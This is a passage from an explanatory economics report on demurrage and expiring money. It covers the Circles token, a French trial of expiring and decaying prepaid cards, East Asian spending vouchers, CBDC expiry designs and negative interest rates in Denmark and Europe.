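The first version of Circles opened in 2020 and attracted more than 100,000 accounts, but it was awkward to use and its CRC tokens were hard to sell, according to Blockworks' *Circles V2 reimagines fair money for all*. Vendors in Berlin and Bali accepted CRC for groceries and drinks in early pilots. A second version, released in May 2025, has a better phone app and lets users support the price of their own CRC by depositing other assets.

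Gnosis (2026), the blockchain group that supports Circles, reports that Circles had 25,391 registered people at the end of June 2026. Only 8,859 of them were creating at least 80% of the CRC they were entitled to, though that was more than double the number three months earlier. There were 874 "backers", who had each invested $100 in their own CRC and the system. These figures are management estimates. Some of the growth may come from a programme, launched in May, that gave ten euros' worth of CRC to new cardholders and to the people who referred them.

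The price is harder to establish. A press release published by DL News at the launch of the second version gave an expected price of one to five US cents per CRC. Gnosis' *Card reward program details* values one CRC at one euro cent, but that rate is for calculating card rewards and may not be what a seller would get. According to Gnosis, only backers and people connected to them can exchange CRC in its app, and often they can't exchange their whole balance.

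At one euro cent per CRC, a year's issue is worth about 88 euros per person, and the full level of 120,804 CRC is worth about 1,200 euros. If all 8,859 active users created their full entitlement, the yearly total would be worth less than 800,000 euros. App users may receive less, because Gnosis lists three possible fees, each a twelfth of newly created CRC.

Gnosis called the app's growth "linear" and said this was not good enough for a consumer product. It cut the team and decided to separate the app from the company. Holders of Gnosis's own token backed the separation with 96.86% in favour in a vote that closed in August 2026, according to the data site DefiLlama.

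## Controlled experiments on money that expires

*Five Facts about MPCs* (Boehm, Fize and Jaravel, 2025) reports on a 2022 trial in France in which 915 bank customers each received a prepaid card with €300 on it. Some cards kept their value, some expired after three weeks, and some lost about 10% a week. The cards that kept their value provided what Wörgl and the Chiemgauer lacked, a matching form of money without a charge. "MPC" stands for marginal propensity to consume, the share of extra money a household spends within a given time.

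### Three kinds of card

The researchers drew participants at random from customers of the banking group Crédit Mutuel Alliance Fédérale who were aged 25 to 75, often paid by card, and lived in households with no account at another bank. The bank's records therefore covered most of their everyday spending. About 85,000 similar households that received nothing served as the control group.

The cards arrived around 2 May, when eurozone interest rates were still at zero. Holders could spend the money anywhere that took Mastercard, but they could not withdraw it as cash or transfer it to another account. Money left on the plain card went to the holder's main account in October. The expiring card stopped working on 24 May, and its holder lost whatever remained. From 9 May, the decaying card lost €30 every Monday if the balance was above €200, €20 if it was between €100 and €200, and €10 if it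 was lower. An unused decaying card would have been empty after 17 weeks.

A household can spend money from the card without increasing its total spending. Someone who buys €300 of groceries with the card, and leaves €300 in her current account that she would otherwise have spent, has an MPC of zero. The researchers therefore added up everything each household spent by card and in cash, including from its main account, and compared the total with what control households spent in the same weeks.

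| Card | Participants | Fate of unspent money | Extra spending after four weeks | MPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 379 | Returned after five months | €70 | 23% |
| Decaying | 268 | Shrank by about 10% a week | €106 | 35% |
| Expiring | 268 | Lost after three weeks | €183 | 61% |

The expiry date more than doubled the extra spending. Holders of the expiring card spent about €65 more than the control group in the first week and about €50 more in each of the next two. Their spending then returned to normal but did not drop below it, so they do not seem to have just brought forward their June shopping. If the expiry date made no difference, a gap as large as the 38 points between the expiring and plain cards would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The estimated gap was larger after two and three months, but those estimates were too noisy to rule out chance.

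Recipients of the expiring card lost about 16% of the money to expiry, or €48 per card on average, and holders of the decaying card lost about the same share. Some recipients never used the card. Among those who did, the marginal propensity to consume for the expiring card was 70%.

### The weekly deduction as a test of demurrage

The decaying card is the closest direct test of demurrage so far, and its result is much weaker. Its holders spent about €130 extra in the first week, before the first deduction, and nothing extra after that. Over four weeks, their MPC was 12 percentage points higher than that of plain-card holders. This gap was not statistically significant after four, eight or twelve weeks, and it could easily be chance, because the group had only 268 people and household spending varies a great deal from week to week.

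Some results suggest that the deduction had an effect. The three groups' spending paths over twelve weeks differed by more than chance would explain. Boehm and colleagues also estimated each household's marginal propensity to consume, and the median was 53% for the decaying card and 28% for the plain one. A larger trial might well confirm the difference.

However, the trial's rate of 10% a week was a hundred times the one Gesell proposed, and would leave money with less than half a percent of its value after a year. At Gesell's 0.1% a week, the first deduction from a €300 card would have been 30 cents, which few people would rearrange their shopping to avoid. A permanent charge on everyone's whole bank balance would involve larger sums, but the trial did not test that, and the researchers say it cannot show how households would behave if their main account had a negative interest rate.

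The result also helps to explain why decaying currencies circulate quickly. On each day of the first week, holders of the decaying card spent more with it on average than holders of the expiring card did with theirs. Gesell expected this faster spending, but much of the money paid for things people would have bought anyway. After the deductions, holders of the decaying card had about €252 of each €300 to spend. If their extra spending totalled €106, the other €146 replaced purchases from their main account, compared with only about €69 for the expiring card. The same may have happened with schillings in Wörgl, so fast circulation of a decaying currency is poor evidence of extra trade.

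### Why people did not use the card first

The expiry date should hardly have mattered. The average household in the sample spent about €418 a week by card and in cash, so it could have used the €300 for its normal shopping in about a week and left its own money in the bank. It would have lost nothing and had no more reason to buy extra things than a household with the plain card. Nearly all households could have done this, because 88% of those with the expiring card spent at least €300 from their main account on purchases small enough for the card in the three weeks before the expiry date.

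In an earlier draft, Boehm, Fize and Jaravel (2024) calculated the share of households each day that paid with another card even though the new one had enough money on it to cover all their card purchases that day. More than a week into the trial, the share was still above 15%, excluding households that never used the new card or had €20 or less left on it. The pattern was the same for adults living alone, so partners shopping without the card can't fully explain it.

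Money is fungible when a euro in one place is as good as a euro in another, but the participants did not treat their money this way. Impatience alone does not explain the results, because impatient people would have been equally impatient with all three cards. Obedience does not explain them either. Half of the participants received a letter urging them to spend quickly, choose French products and buy things they would not normally buy, but they spent about as much as the others.

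The researchers suggest that people saw the card as special money for treats and felt uneasy using it for ordinary groceries. Finding a treat takes some effort, and a deadline prompts people to make that effort. Three weeks is long enough to choose a restaurant or book something enjoyable, but a deduction after one week leaves less time, so more people used the card for their normal shopping. The purchases fit this explanation only partly. More than half of the extra spending with the expiring card went on services, but half of the extra spending with the decaying card went on durable goods such as furniture and electronics, which also take time to choose.

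Familiarity may also have mattered. Most people have used gift vouchers and know to spend them before they expire. A card whose balance shrinks every Monday is strange, and people who stopped to think about it may have realised that they could use it for their usual shopping. Some people may also have forgotten about the card. The trial does not show which of these explanations is right.

If the special-money explanation is right, the trial is limited as evidence about a whole currency that expires. The €300 stood out because the rest of the household's money was ordinary. If wages, savings and pensions were all in expiring money, none of it would feel like a windfall, and the extra spending might largely disappear.

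### Households with savings

Standard models predict that people with plenty of savings will spend little of a small gift, because they can already buy what they want. In the trial, the MPC fell as liquid wealth (money in current and savings accounts, less short-term debts) rose, but it remained high even among households whose liquid wealth was more than twice their monthly income. Boehm and colleagues cite other studies with similar results, including one of payments from Alaska's public investment fund. However, a study of ordinary monthly changes in pay found an MPC close to zero among people with large liquid savings.

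Income made a bigger difference. In an even earlier draft, Boehm, Fize and Jaravel (2023) reported that the lowest-income quarter of households had spent about 75% of the gift after three months, while the highest-income quarter had spent almost none of it. These figures are rough because each quarter had only around 230 recipients, but the final paper also found that households with higher incomes had a lower MPC over the first four weeks.

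None of these households had wealth like that of AI company founders. Twice the sample's average monthly income of about €2,650 is about €5,300. The results suggest that having savings does not by itself stop people from responding to a deadline, at least when the sum is €300.

People have more reason to pay attention when the sums are larger. The most anyone in the trial could lose by ignoring the card was €300. At the decaying card's rate, the hypothetical founder from the first section, with 10 million in the bank and 10 billion in total, would lose a million in the first week. The founder could quickly pay someone to move the money, but the trial's participants could not move theirs, because the card's rules stopped them from turning the balance into cash, savings or shares. Larger windfalls also seem to last longer. Norwegian lottery winners, who won $9,200 on average, spread their extra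 spending over several years.

The money was also a one-time gift. Demurrage would each year take part of what people already have, and they might react to that quite differently. Even if the founder responded by spending all 10 million on holidays and paintings, the fortune would shrink by only 0.1%.

The trial is more useful for the problem of idle money. In a slump like the one Imas describes, an expiring payment seems a good way to get more spending from a given budget. Net of the money recipients lost, the expiring card produced about 75 cents of extra spending per euro, compared with 40 cents for the decaying card. Several governments have issued expiring vouchers to increase spending. The extra spending becomes income for businesses, and their owners receive part of it.

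### Money that loses value in the laboratory

Laboratory economists have also studied how money that is costly to hold affects trade. *Inflation, Output, and Welfare in the Laboratory* (Jiang, Puzzello and Zhang, 2023) tested the theory that inflation discourages trade and production. In experiments at the Bank of Canada and two American universities, the researchers created small economies where participants needed money to buy goods and could earn it in one market to spend in the next.

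The researchers compared a constant money supply with one that grew by 15% or 30% a period. Prices rose at close to the same rates. A unit of money therefore lost about 13% or 23% of its buying power each period, which makes the effect on its holder similar to a very heavy demurrage charge. They also varied who received the new money:

- When a computer spent it on goods, as a government might, output and participants' welfare both fell significantly.
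- When consumers received equal payments, output fell significantly, but by less.
- When everyone received new money in proportion to what they already held, there was no significant effect, because the payment made up for the inflation.

Theory had predicted that trade would suffer equally whether the government spent the proceeds or paid them out in equal shares. The observed difference matters for designs such as Anwar's and Circles because it suggests that sharing the proceeds equally reduces the damage to trade but does not remove it.

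An earlier experiment by Duffy and Puzzello found the opposite. Participants produced more when the money supply grew by 16.67% a period through equal payments than when it stayed constant. Jiang and colleagues think the design may explain part of the disagreement. In the earlier study, people met in pairs, one side made a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and buyer and seller roles changed at random. So the effect of moderate inflation on output in the laboratory remains uncertain.

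Anbarci, Dutu and Feltovich (2013) put a more direct charge on holding money in *Inflation tax in the lab*. Buyers saw sellers' posted prices before deciding how much cash to carry, and they paid a cost to carry it. Across 193 participants and 2,322 trading rounds, cash holdings, output and welfare all fell as the cost rose. Participants made each choice separately, though, and did not build up balances over time as people do with real money.

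These results are weaker evidence against Gesell than they appear, because he was thinking of an economy with unsold goods and unemployed workers. In the market that Jiang and colleagues modelled, prices adjust until buyers and sellers agree on the quantity, so there is no slump that faster spending could end. The experiments are better evidence of the harm a heavy charge does when the economy is working normally. They don't show how a charge would affect share prices, because participants could not invest in companies.

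*Money, inflation tax, and trading behavior* did give participants something other than money to hold. Players traded goods that cost different amounts to store, and the experimenters imposed an inflation tax by confiscating some players' money at random. Players then became less willing to accept money for a good with a low storage cost, which played much the same part as gold in Keynes's list of substitutes. The tax otherwise had no significant effect on their trading strategies, and it seems to have distorted production only modestly.

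## National vouchers and central bank digital currencies with expiry dates

Governments in East Asia have given expiring money to tens of millions of people at a time. They designed these programmes to raise spending in a weak economy, not to redistribute wealth, but the results show how people respond when a whole country faces a spending deadline. Central banks now also issue or test digital money that could permanently carry similar expiry rules.

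### Japan's coupons of 1999

In spring 1999 the Japanese government gave 31 million people, about a quarter of the population, ¥20,000 each (about $200) in coupons. Families of any income received this amount for every child under 15, and poorer people over 65 received it too. The programme cost ¥620 billion. Recipients could use the coupons only in their own town or village, and not for taxes, utility bills or debts. The coupons expired on 30 September, by which time people had spent 99.6% of them.

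Almost any family can spend ¥20,000 on groceries in six months, so the high rate of use does not show that the coupons led to new spending. To find out, Hori, Hsieh and Shimizutani (2009), in *The Response of Household Expenditure to Anticipated Income Changes*, compared families with different numbers of children. If the coupons raised spending, a family with three children should have increased its spending more than a family with one. They used data from 1990 to 1998 to allow for the usual differences in spring spending between large and small families.

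They found an effect on "semi-durables", such as clothes, shoes and books. When coupons raised a family's monthly income by 1%, its spending on these goods rose by about 1.3% in March. Semi-durables took up about 5.5% of income, and only 27% of families with children had used their coupons by then, so the MPC on these goods was about

1.29 × 0.055 / 0.27 = 0.26.

A ¥20,000 coupon led to about ¥5,200 of extra spending on clothes, shoes and similar goods. There was little sign of extra spending on food or services. The estimate for all spending except durable goods was too imprecise to distinguish a moderate effect from none.

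The team's estimate of the marginal propensity to consume (MPC) also changed as they reworked the data. In 2002, *Did the Shopping Coupon Program Stimulate Consumption?*, by Hori, Hsieh and colleagues, estimated an MPC of 0.2 to 0.3 in the first month but only 0.1 over three or four months, because families later cut back their spending. The 2009 version found no later cutback. *Evaluating Hong Kong Consumption Voucher Scheme* lists an MPC of 0.1 to 0.2 for the 2010 journal version.

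Hori and colleagues doubted from the start that the coupon's expiry date would have a lasting effect. They argued that families might stock up on goods that keep, but would then buy less of them later, so in the long run a coupon should raise spending by as much as a tax cut of the same value.

### Taiwan and South Korea

In January 2009, Taiwan gave every citizen NT$3,600 (about $108) in vouchers that expired at the end of September. On the first day, a restaurant owner in a Taipei suburb told the broadcaster PRI that customers had already paid him more than NT$2,000 in vouchers.

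Everyone received the same amount, so researchers had no group without vouchers for comparison. In *Understanding Consumption Behavior*, Kan, Peng and Wang (2017) instead surveyed recipients about which voucher purchases they would have made anyway, and counted only the rest as new spending. They estimated the marginal propensity to consume at about one quarter.

South Korea ran a much larger programme in 2025, paying out ₩13.5 trillion in "consumption coupons". From 21 July everyone could claim at least ₩150,000 (roughly $100), with extra for poorer people and for those living outside the Seoul area. From 22 September the 90% of people with the lowest incomes could claim another ₩100,000. Recipients had to spend all the coupons by 30 November, in their home area, and mostly at businesses with yearly sales of no more than ₩3 billion. Department stores, large supermarkets and online shops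 could not take part.

Most people took the money on a credit or debit card, and they spent 99.8% of it in time. Few waited for the deadline. Customers of one large card company spent 71% of the first round's money within three weeks. There was a small rush in the last week of November, when people spent 6.4% of the second round's money, up from 4.8% the week before.

In *Assessment of the Economic Effect of Livelihood Recovery Consumption Coupons* (2026), Ha, Ryu and colleagues at the Bank of Korea, the country's central bank, matched small businesses that accepted coupons with similar businesses that did not. Sales rose 2.91% more at the businesses that accepted them. Nationwide, the extra sales came to ₩2.8 trillion, or about 31% of the coupon money paid through cards. Other ways of making the comparison gave between 16% and 40%.

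That figure measures the small businesses' gain, which may differ from the rise in total spending. If someone with a coupon eats at a local restaurant instead of a big one, the local restaurant gains but total spending stays the same. Sales at businesses above the size limit did fall after the coupons began. The figure also misses some spending, because people who paid for groceries by coupon had cash left over for places that did not take coupons. The researchers think some of that cash went to larger hospitals.

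Their other method, a survey like Taiwan's, gave an MPC of 0.20 overall, 0.25 for the poorest fifth of households and 0.17 for the richest fifth. The answers depend on people's guesses about what they would have done otherwise, and Ha and colleagues warn that some purchases may have been counted as new when people had only made them earlier than planned. They estimate that the programme raised South Korea's output in 2025 by about 0.12%.

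Asia Business Daily reported a higher estimate, a net gain for small businesses of ₩5.86 trillion, or 43% of all the money. The researcher who presented the estimate attributed the gain to the combination of a deadline, a limited choice of shops and extra money for poor households during a long downturn, so the estimate does not isolate the effect of the deadline.

A successor followed in 2026, after war in the Middle East pushed up oil prices. The government offered a relief payment to the 70% of people with the lowest incomes, who had until 31 August to spend it. According to *98% Apply for High Oil Price Relief Payment* (Jin, 2026), 35.4 million of the 36.1 million people who qualified applied, and the payments came to ₩6.11 trillion.

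### China's discount coupons

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Chinese cities used a different kind of voucher, which gave a discount to people who spent a minimum amount of their own money. VoxChina, which publishes summaries of economic research, describes one that took ¥18 off a food delivery order of at least ¥54.

Suppose three people each have a government coupon that takes ¥18 off a food order of at least ¥54. The first would have ordered nothing and now orders ¥54 of food, which is ¥54 of new spending. The second would have ordered ¥40 of food and adds a dish to reach ¥54, which is ¥14 of new spending. The third would have ordered ¥54 of food anyway, so her spending does not change. The government pays ¥18 each time, so the result depends on how many people would otherwise have spent less than ¥54, and how much less.

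Shaoxing, a city of 5 million people, ran a six-week programme of expiring coupons in 2020. People claimed them online, first come, first served, so in *“Quick Response” Economic Stimulus*, Xing and colleagues could compare people who just managed to get a coupon with people who reached the website moments too late. Those who got coupons spent an extra $3 of their own money for every $1 of subsidy, many times the effect in Japan, Taiwan or South Korea.

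The minimum purchase explains this better than the deadline does, since the other programmes also had deadlines. The coupons' minimum also drew people toward more expensive options, so large firms that sell pricier goods gained most. The researchers suggest lowering the minimum to reduce this effect. Their data come from a single mobile platform, and some of the extra spending may be purchases that winners would otherwise have made elsewhere.

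| Programme | Amount | Time limit | Comparison | New spending per unit of public money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1999 | ¥620 billion | Six months | Families with more or fewer children | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Taiwan, 2009 | NT$3,600 each | About eight months | Survey | About 0.25 |
| Shaoxing, 2020 | Discounts on a minimum purchase | Six-week programme | People who just won or just missed a coupon | About 3, from people's own money |
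| South Korea, 2025 | ₩13.5 trillion | About four months | Survey | 0.20 |

### Vouchers compared with cash

Cash with no expiry date has had about the same effect on spending as the Japanese, Taiwanese and South Korean vouchers. *Marginal Propensity to Consume to Two-Time Income Shocks* (2023) uses bank records to estimate an MPC of about 0.2 for both rounds of the Japanese government's pandemic payments to households. *Cash, Tax Cuts or Points, Which Is Preferable?* (Yamaguchi and Kanda, 2025), a Daiwa Institute of Research review of Japanese studies, found no clear difference between cash, tax cuts and coupons, with most estimates between 0.1 and 0.3.

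These results seem to conflict with the French trial, in which an expiry date more than doubled extra spending. The length of the deadline may explain the difference. The French cards expired after three weeks, and recipients lost some of the money. The national programmes gave people months, and almost nobody lost anything. A deadline that people can meet by doing their normal shopping gives them little reason to buy more. Governments could set shorter deadlines, but more people would then lose money, and those who are ill or live far from the shops would probably lose the most.

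The comparison is rough because the programmes took place in different years, and surveys and bank records may produce different results even for the same payment. Still, these programmes give little reason to think that a national currency with an expiry date would transform spending.

### China's digital yuan

A central bank digital currency (CBDC) is digital money that is a direct claim on the central bank, as banknotes are. China has already issued some of its CBDC, the digital yuan, with a deadline for spending it. The World Bank blog post *Expiring money (Part I)* describes how the Luohu district of Shenzhen gave away 10 million digital yuan in October 2020. About 50,000 people each won 200 yuan (about $30) to spend at chosen shops between 12 and 18 October. Shenzhen held a similar giveaway in January 2021 and gave winners less than a week to spend the money. The authorities took back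 what winners had not spent.

Only the gifts expired. People could also load digital yuan from their own bank accounts, and that money had no deadline.

Since then China has made the digital yuan more attractive to hold. It originally paid no interest, like cash. Under a People's Bank of China plan that took effect on 1 January 2026, banks pay interest on digital yuan in wallets whose owners have verified their identity, much as they do on current accounts, and deposit insurance covers the balances. A system that adds interest every quarter could just as easily deduct a charge, but the Chinese authorities want more people to use the currency, and demurrage would discourage them.

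### How a ledger can make money decay

A central bank could charge demurrage on digital balances without stamps through a rule in the ledger, as Circles does. The simplest rule is a negative interest rate on every balance.

The operator could instead charge only the part of a balance above a threshold. If *B* is the balance, *T* the threshold and *d* the yearly rate, the charge is

*d* × (*B* − *T*) when *B* is larger than *T*, and zero otherwise.

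If demurrage were 5% a year on the part of a balance above 10,000, the hypothetical nurse from the first section would pay nothing on a bank balance of 10,000, and the founder would pay 499,500 on 10 million. The threshold removes the main unfairness of ordinary demurrage, which is that it falls more heavily on people like the nurse.

A threshold works only if each person has one account or the operator can add up all of a person's accounts. Otherwise the founder could split the 10 million among a thousand accounts of 10,000 and pay nothing. Companies are a harder problem, because a factory that collects money all month to pay 500 workers holds a large balance without being rich. The operator would need a separate rule for businesses, which would give wealthy people a reason to keep their cash in a company.

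The most complicated option is to give each unit its own expiry date. Suppose a wallet contains 100 units that expire on 31 May and 200 that expire on 30 June, and its owner pays a bill of 150. The software has to choose which units to send. Sending the oldest first protects the payer, but the recipient then has to spend 100 units by 31 May and 50 by 30 June. After a few payments, an ordinary shop's wallet could hold money with dozens of different dates.

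The World Bank post suggests a "resettable timer" to avoid this. Every holder would get the same period, say 90 days, because the clock would restart each time the money changed hands. Each unit would have to change hands at least about four times a year (365 / 90). This is slightly slower than the Chiemgauer circulated in 2015, so the timer would mainly affect savings and hardly affect money that people use for shopping.

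Two friends could easily defeat the timer by sending each other their savings every 89 days, and a company could do the same with a subsidiary. To stop this, the central bank would have to examine who pays whom and judge which payments were genuine. The post also predicts that expiring money would permanently raise demand, other things being equal, but this assumes that holders spend it on goods and services. They could also reset the timer by transferring the money to a friend or buying shares.

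### Programmable money and programmable payments

In the narrow sense, "programmable money" is money whose units carry a rule that binds whoever holds them, such as an expiry date or a ban on buying alcohol. People often also use the term for programmable payments, which are instructions to move ordinary money when a condition is met, such as a standing order for rent. The World Bank post discusses both under one name. Its example of a refrigerator that orders milk when supplies run low is a programmable payment, because the dairy receives money it can spend on anything.

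Only programmable money can decay, and some legislators want to ban programmable money. Most of the Bank of England's recent work concerns payments instead. Kiffmeister's #Fintech Daily Digest (2026), written by a former International Monetary Fund specialist, summarises the Bank's update on its Digital Pound Lab, which finished a second phase of tests in July 2026. In one demonstration, friends put money into a shared "kitty" that could be moved only when an agreed condition was met. Another test let customers pay tiny amounts continuously for a service as they used it. Private firms tried payments between businesses that go through automatically under the terms of a contract.

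Pounds keep their full value in all of these examples, even while locked, and the person who eventually receives a locked pound can hold it for as long as they like. The Bank also said it was not endorsing the participants' designs as policy.

India is more interested in programmable money. In a report that Kiffmeister also summarises, the financial information company S&P Global argues that programmability and efficient settlement are better tests of India's digital rupee than the number of people with a wallet. Indians use the digital rupee for far fewer everyday payments than UPI, the country's instant payment system. S&P Global sees a role for it in directing public money to particular uses. A government could pay a subsidy that farmers can spend only on fertiliser and only before the planting season ends. This would be a digital voucher, and the expiry date would again apply to a payment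 from the state.

### Why units with different dates are not equal

Money is convenient partly because nobody has to ask which pound they are getting. *Money and the architecture of trust* (Aldasoro, 2026), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, argues that the critical price in a monetary system is "par". This is the price at which a bank deposit converts into cash or central bank reserves, and it must always be exactly one. The paper applies the idea to gold, bitcoin and stablecoins (digital tokens that promise a fixed value). Money with an expiry date has the same difficulty staying at par, but within a single currency.

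A shop that pays its suppliers once a week may not be able to spend all the money it receives that expires in five days. If it expects to pass on only 90% of such money in time, 100 expiring units are worth 90 fresh ones to it. It will either refuse them or charge 111 for something that costs 100 in fresh money. Prices would then depend on the money's expiry date, which shops would have to check at every sale. Zhang and colleagues rejected fixed expiry dates for PoPCoin for this reason.

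The problem is worse if nobody promises to redeem the units at the end. If they expire at midnight on 30 June, whoever accepts them last loses their full value, so shops refuse them on that day. Anyone offered them on 29 June knows this and refuses them too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day, so people with perfect foresight would never accept such money. Real shopkeepers would not think so far ahead, but they would become cautious in the final weeks, when the deadline was supposed to make people spend.

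Vouchers avoid the difficulty because someone promises the shop full value. When a South Korean café accepted a coupon by card, the card company paid it in ordinary won. Only the customer faced the deadline, so the café could treat a coupon like any other payment. The drawback is that the expiry date applies to only one purchase. The café owner can then keep the money in a savings account for years.

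If a government wanted the deadline to bind shops as well as their customers, it could order shops to accept expiring money at face value. Shops would then bear the losses, which they could recover by raising prices for everyone. The World Bank's resettable timer is gentler because each payment restarts the 90 days, but people can avoid expiry by passing money back and forth.

A charge on balances avoids the objection because it applies to the whole account, so every unit remains the same. A shop that holds its takings for ten days loses about 0.14% to a 5% annual charge, much less than many shops pay in card fees. This is the most practical digital design for money that keeps losing value as it circulates. Keynes's objection about uncharged bank deposits would still apply.

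### Who faces the deadline

Vouchers gave recipients small sums they would not otherwise have had, and the rules often excluded wealthier people. Financial News (2026) reports that South Korea's oil price relief excluded households whose property was assessed for tax at more than ₩1.2 billion, or whose income from financial assets was above ₩20 million. These limits make sense for a relief payment, but they also mean that the excluded households had no expiring money to lose.

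*95 Billion Won Still Left* (Baek, 2026) reports that about ₩95 billion, around 1.6% of the total, was still unspent the day before the deadline. That is an average of about ₩2,700, or less than $2, per applicant. The state reclaims whatever recipients do not spend, according to The Herald Business. The loss is small, but it fell only on lower-income households, which the government had chosen because they had little.

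A central bank with a digital currency could reverse this by charging only holdings above a threshold, but none of these programmes has tried it. Such a charge would barely reduce the founder's fortune, which is almost entirely in shares. Paying AI dividends to the public in expiring money would not change that if the money worked like the existing vouchers. People would have to spend the dividends by a certain date, but an AI company that sold them subscriptions would receive ordinary money that does not expire.

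## How savers escape when money loses value

No country has charged its whole population for holding money, but the central banks of Denmark, the euro area, Switzerland, Sweden and Japan came close between 2012 and 2024 by setting interest rates below zero. Commercial banks paid to keep money at the central banks, and some passed the charge on to their customers. In Denmark, it eventually applied to two-thirds of household deposits.

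### Five central banks below zero

*Negative Interest Rate Policies*, by Brandão-Marques, Casiraghi and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (2021), lists every change in these rates up to 2020. The table adds the dates when the later ones ended.

| Area | Years below zero | Lowest rate | Yearly charge on 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 2012–14, 2014–22 | −0.75% | 7.50 |
| Euro area | 2014–22 | −0.50% | 5.00 |
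| Switzerland | 2015–22 | −0.75% | 7.50 |
| Sweden | 2015–20 | −0.50% | 5.00 |
| Japan | 2016–24 | −0.10% | 1.00 |

Gesell's stamps would have taken about 51 units, nearly seven times as much as the Danish and Swiss rates. No central bank has a negative rate now. The Swiss National Bank (SNB) kept its rate at 0% in September 2026 (SNB, *Monetary policy assessment of September 2026*, 2026), the lowest in the world (Le News, *Swiss central bank maintains world's lowest rate*, 2026).

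Commercial banks rarely passed negative rates on to households at first. *Banks and Negative Interest Rates* (Heider, Saidi and Schepens, 2020) reports that shortly after the European Central Bank went below zero in 2014, no euro-area bank was charging household depositors, though a few were charging companies. The paper says economists know little about why. One possible reason is that customers might withdraw cash. A negative rate is also easy to notice, and a household can switch banks more easily than a company that depends on its bank for several services.

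Banks raised account fees for households instead of charging them negative rates. A flat fee is harsher on small savers than a negative rate. A fee of €60 a year takes 6% of a €1,000 balance but 0.06% of a €100,000 balance.

*Is there a zero lower bound?* (Altavilla, Burlon and colleagues, 2022) reports that financially sound banks in the euro area charged companies for holding deposits without losing those deposits. Companies that held a lot of cash and had to pay the charge invested more than similar companies that did not, as Gesell would have predicted. But in a 2017 survey by Germany's ifo Institute, about 30% of the affected companies moved money into other investments or repaid loans, and 11% increased their investment in buildings and equipment.

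### What Danish households did

The best evidence on households comes from Denmark, where in December 2019 one bank began charging personal customers 0.75% a year on the part of a balance above 750,000 kroner (about $110,000). Other banks followed and lowered the threshold, and by the end of 2021 nearly all of them charged balances above 100,000 kroner. They also charged the whole balance of anyone whose main account was elsewhere, so customers could not avoid the charge by splitting their money between banks, as a threshold usually allows.

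*Household Behavior Below the Zero Lower Bound* (Andersen, Johannesen and colleagues, 2026) uses tax records to compare customers of the first bank to charge for deposits with customers of the last large bank to do so. All had between 750,000 and 1.5 million kroner on deposit at the end of 2018. Those at the second bank paid nothing until January 2021, so for 13 months similar people faced different rules.

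Customers of the first bank had about 1.1 million kroner on average, and they cut their deposits by about 90,000 kroner more than the others did. They put roughly a third of this into shares, and all of the extra share buying came from people who already owned some. They also paid slightly more into their pensions. Most of the money seems to have gone on consumption, which rose by about 88,000 kroner over two years. These amounts add up to more than the fall in deposits, which the researchers attribute to sampling variation. The researchers found no clear effect on housing or debt.

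A customer with 1.1 million kroner at first paid 0.75% on the 350,000 above the threshold, or 2,625 kroner a year. Moving 90,000 kroner cut that fee by 675 kroner, less than $100. Few people would reorganise their savings for that amount if they thought only about returns. Between 2008 and 2010, Danish banks cut deposit rates by different amounts but kept them above zero, and customers whose rates fell about 0.8 percentage points more than others' did not reduce their deposits.

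Andersen and colleagues later asked 6,231 Danes with savings to imagine a rate cut. A cut from 0% to −1% was up to three times as likely to change their behaviour as one from 2% to 1%. Many of those who said they would spend more said it was because they hated losing money or were angry with the banks. These feelings make it risky to extrapolate from small charges to large ones. If people react mainly to the rate being negative, a charge of 5% may have much less than seven times the effect of 0.75%.

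The consumption figure is also uncertain, partly because the researchers had no direct record of spending. They estimated it from each person's income and change in wealth, so cash hidden at home would count as consumption. Gifts to relatives would too, but the result was no smaller when they looked at whole families. Some of the spending may have been on cars and other durable goods that people would have bought a year later anyway. The researchers estimate that the charge raised Danish consumption in 2020 by 0.5% to 1%.

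In this case, a small charge on large balances made fairly well-off people save less. But they were not rich, and richer people may be better at avoiding such a charge. *What Makes Depositors Tick?* (Cirelli and Olafsson, 2025) analyses Icelandic bank records covering nearly identical safe accounts that paid different interest rates. Customers could switch between them instantly and for free. Most did not respond to the differences, but wealthy households tended to, and the richest tenth earned interest rates about two percentage points higher than the poorest tenth.

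People also kept savings with the state by paying tax early or overpaying it. Some Swiss cantons gave a discount to residents who paid early, but in 2016 the canton of Zug abolished its discount and asked people to pay as late as possible. Swedish tax accounts continued to pay interest for a while after the central bank's rate went below zero, and companies and individuals deliberately overpaid. Taxpayers in Wörgl had also paid early to avoid stamps, but the town was short of money and welcomed the payments.

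### Banks, borrowers and asset prices

A bank earns much of its income from the gap between what it charges borrowers and what it pays depositors. Suppose it lends at 2% and pays 0.5% on deposits, so the gap is 1.5 points. If the central bank cuts its rate by half a point, both rates usually fall by the same amount, to 1.5% and 0%, and the gap doesn't change. After another cut of half a point, loans bring in 1%, but the bank still pays depositors 0% because it is afraid to charge them. The gap is now one point, so the bank earns a third less from it.

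Economists disagree about what banks do next. *Life Below Zero* (Heider, Saidi and Schepens, 2019) found that euro-area banks that relied heavily on deposits lent less than other banks after 2014 and made riskier loans. *Beyond the zero lower bound* (Tan, 2019) found that the most affected banks lent more, but only in mortgages. They may have tried to make up for a smaller gap between loan and deposit rates by lending more.

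Overall bank profits did not fall significantly, according to Brandão-Marques and colleagues, because banks lent more, raised fees and made gains on the securities they held. Small banks and mortgage specialists did worse. Below a certain interest rate, which economists call the reversal rate, further cuts would squeeze banks so hard that they would lend less. One estimate puts this rate at −1% or lower.

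Gesell's charge would probably be far beyond that point if banks could not pass it on. A bank that held central bank money equal to a tenth of its deposits would pay 0.5% of its total deposits every year. That is half of the one-point gap in the example above, before counting any fall in the interest on its loans. If the charge were permanent, banks would therefore have to pass it on to depositors or receive a subsidy.

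The IMF economists found little sign of a general effect on share prices, although Japanese shares rose and bank shares often fell. These cuts are not a fair test of the earlier calculation, in which a one-point fall in required returns raised a share's price by a third, because the cuts were smaller than that and investors expected them to end. Long-term bonds gained more reliably. Yields on government bonds fell, most of all at two years, and their owners made a profit. Most Swiss pension funds paid negative interest on their bank deposits, but their gains on bonds, shares and property were larger than the loss.

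Borrowers gained too. In 2019 the Danish lender Jyske Bank offered a ten-year mortgage at −0.5%, so a customer would pay back slightly less than they had borrowed, before fees. Cheap mortgages tend to push up house prices, which helps homeowners and hurts people saving for a house. It is hard to tell how much negative rates raised prices, because house prices also climbed in the United States and Britain, which never had negative rates. Central banks were also buying bonds on a huge scale, which affected every asset price.

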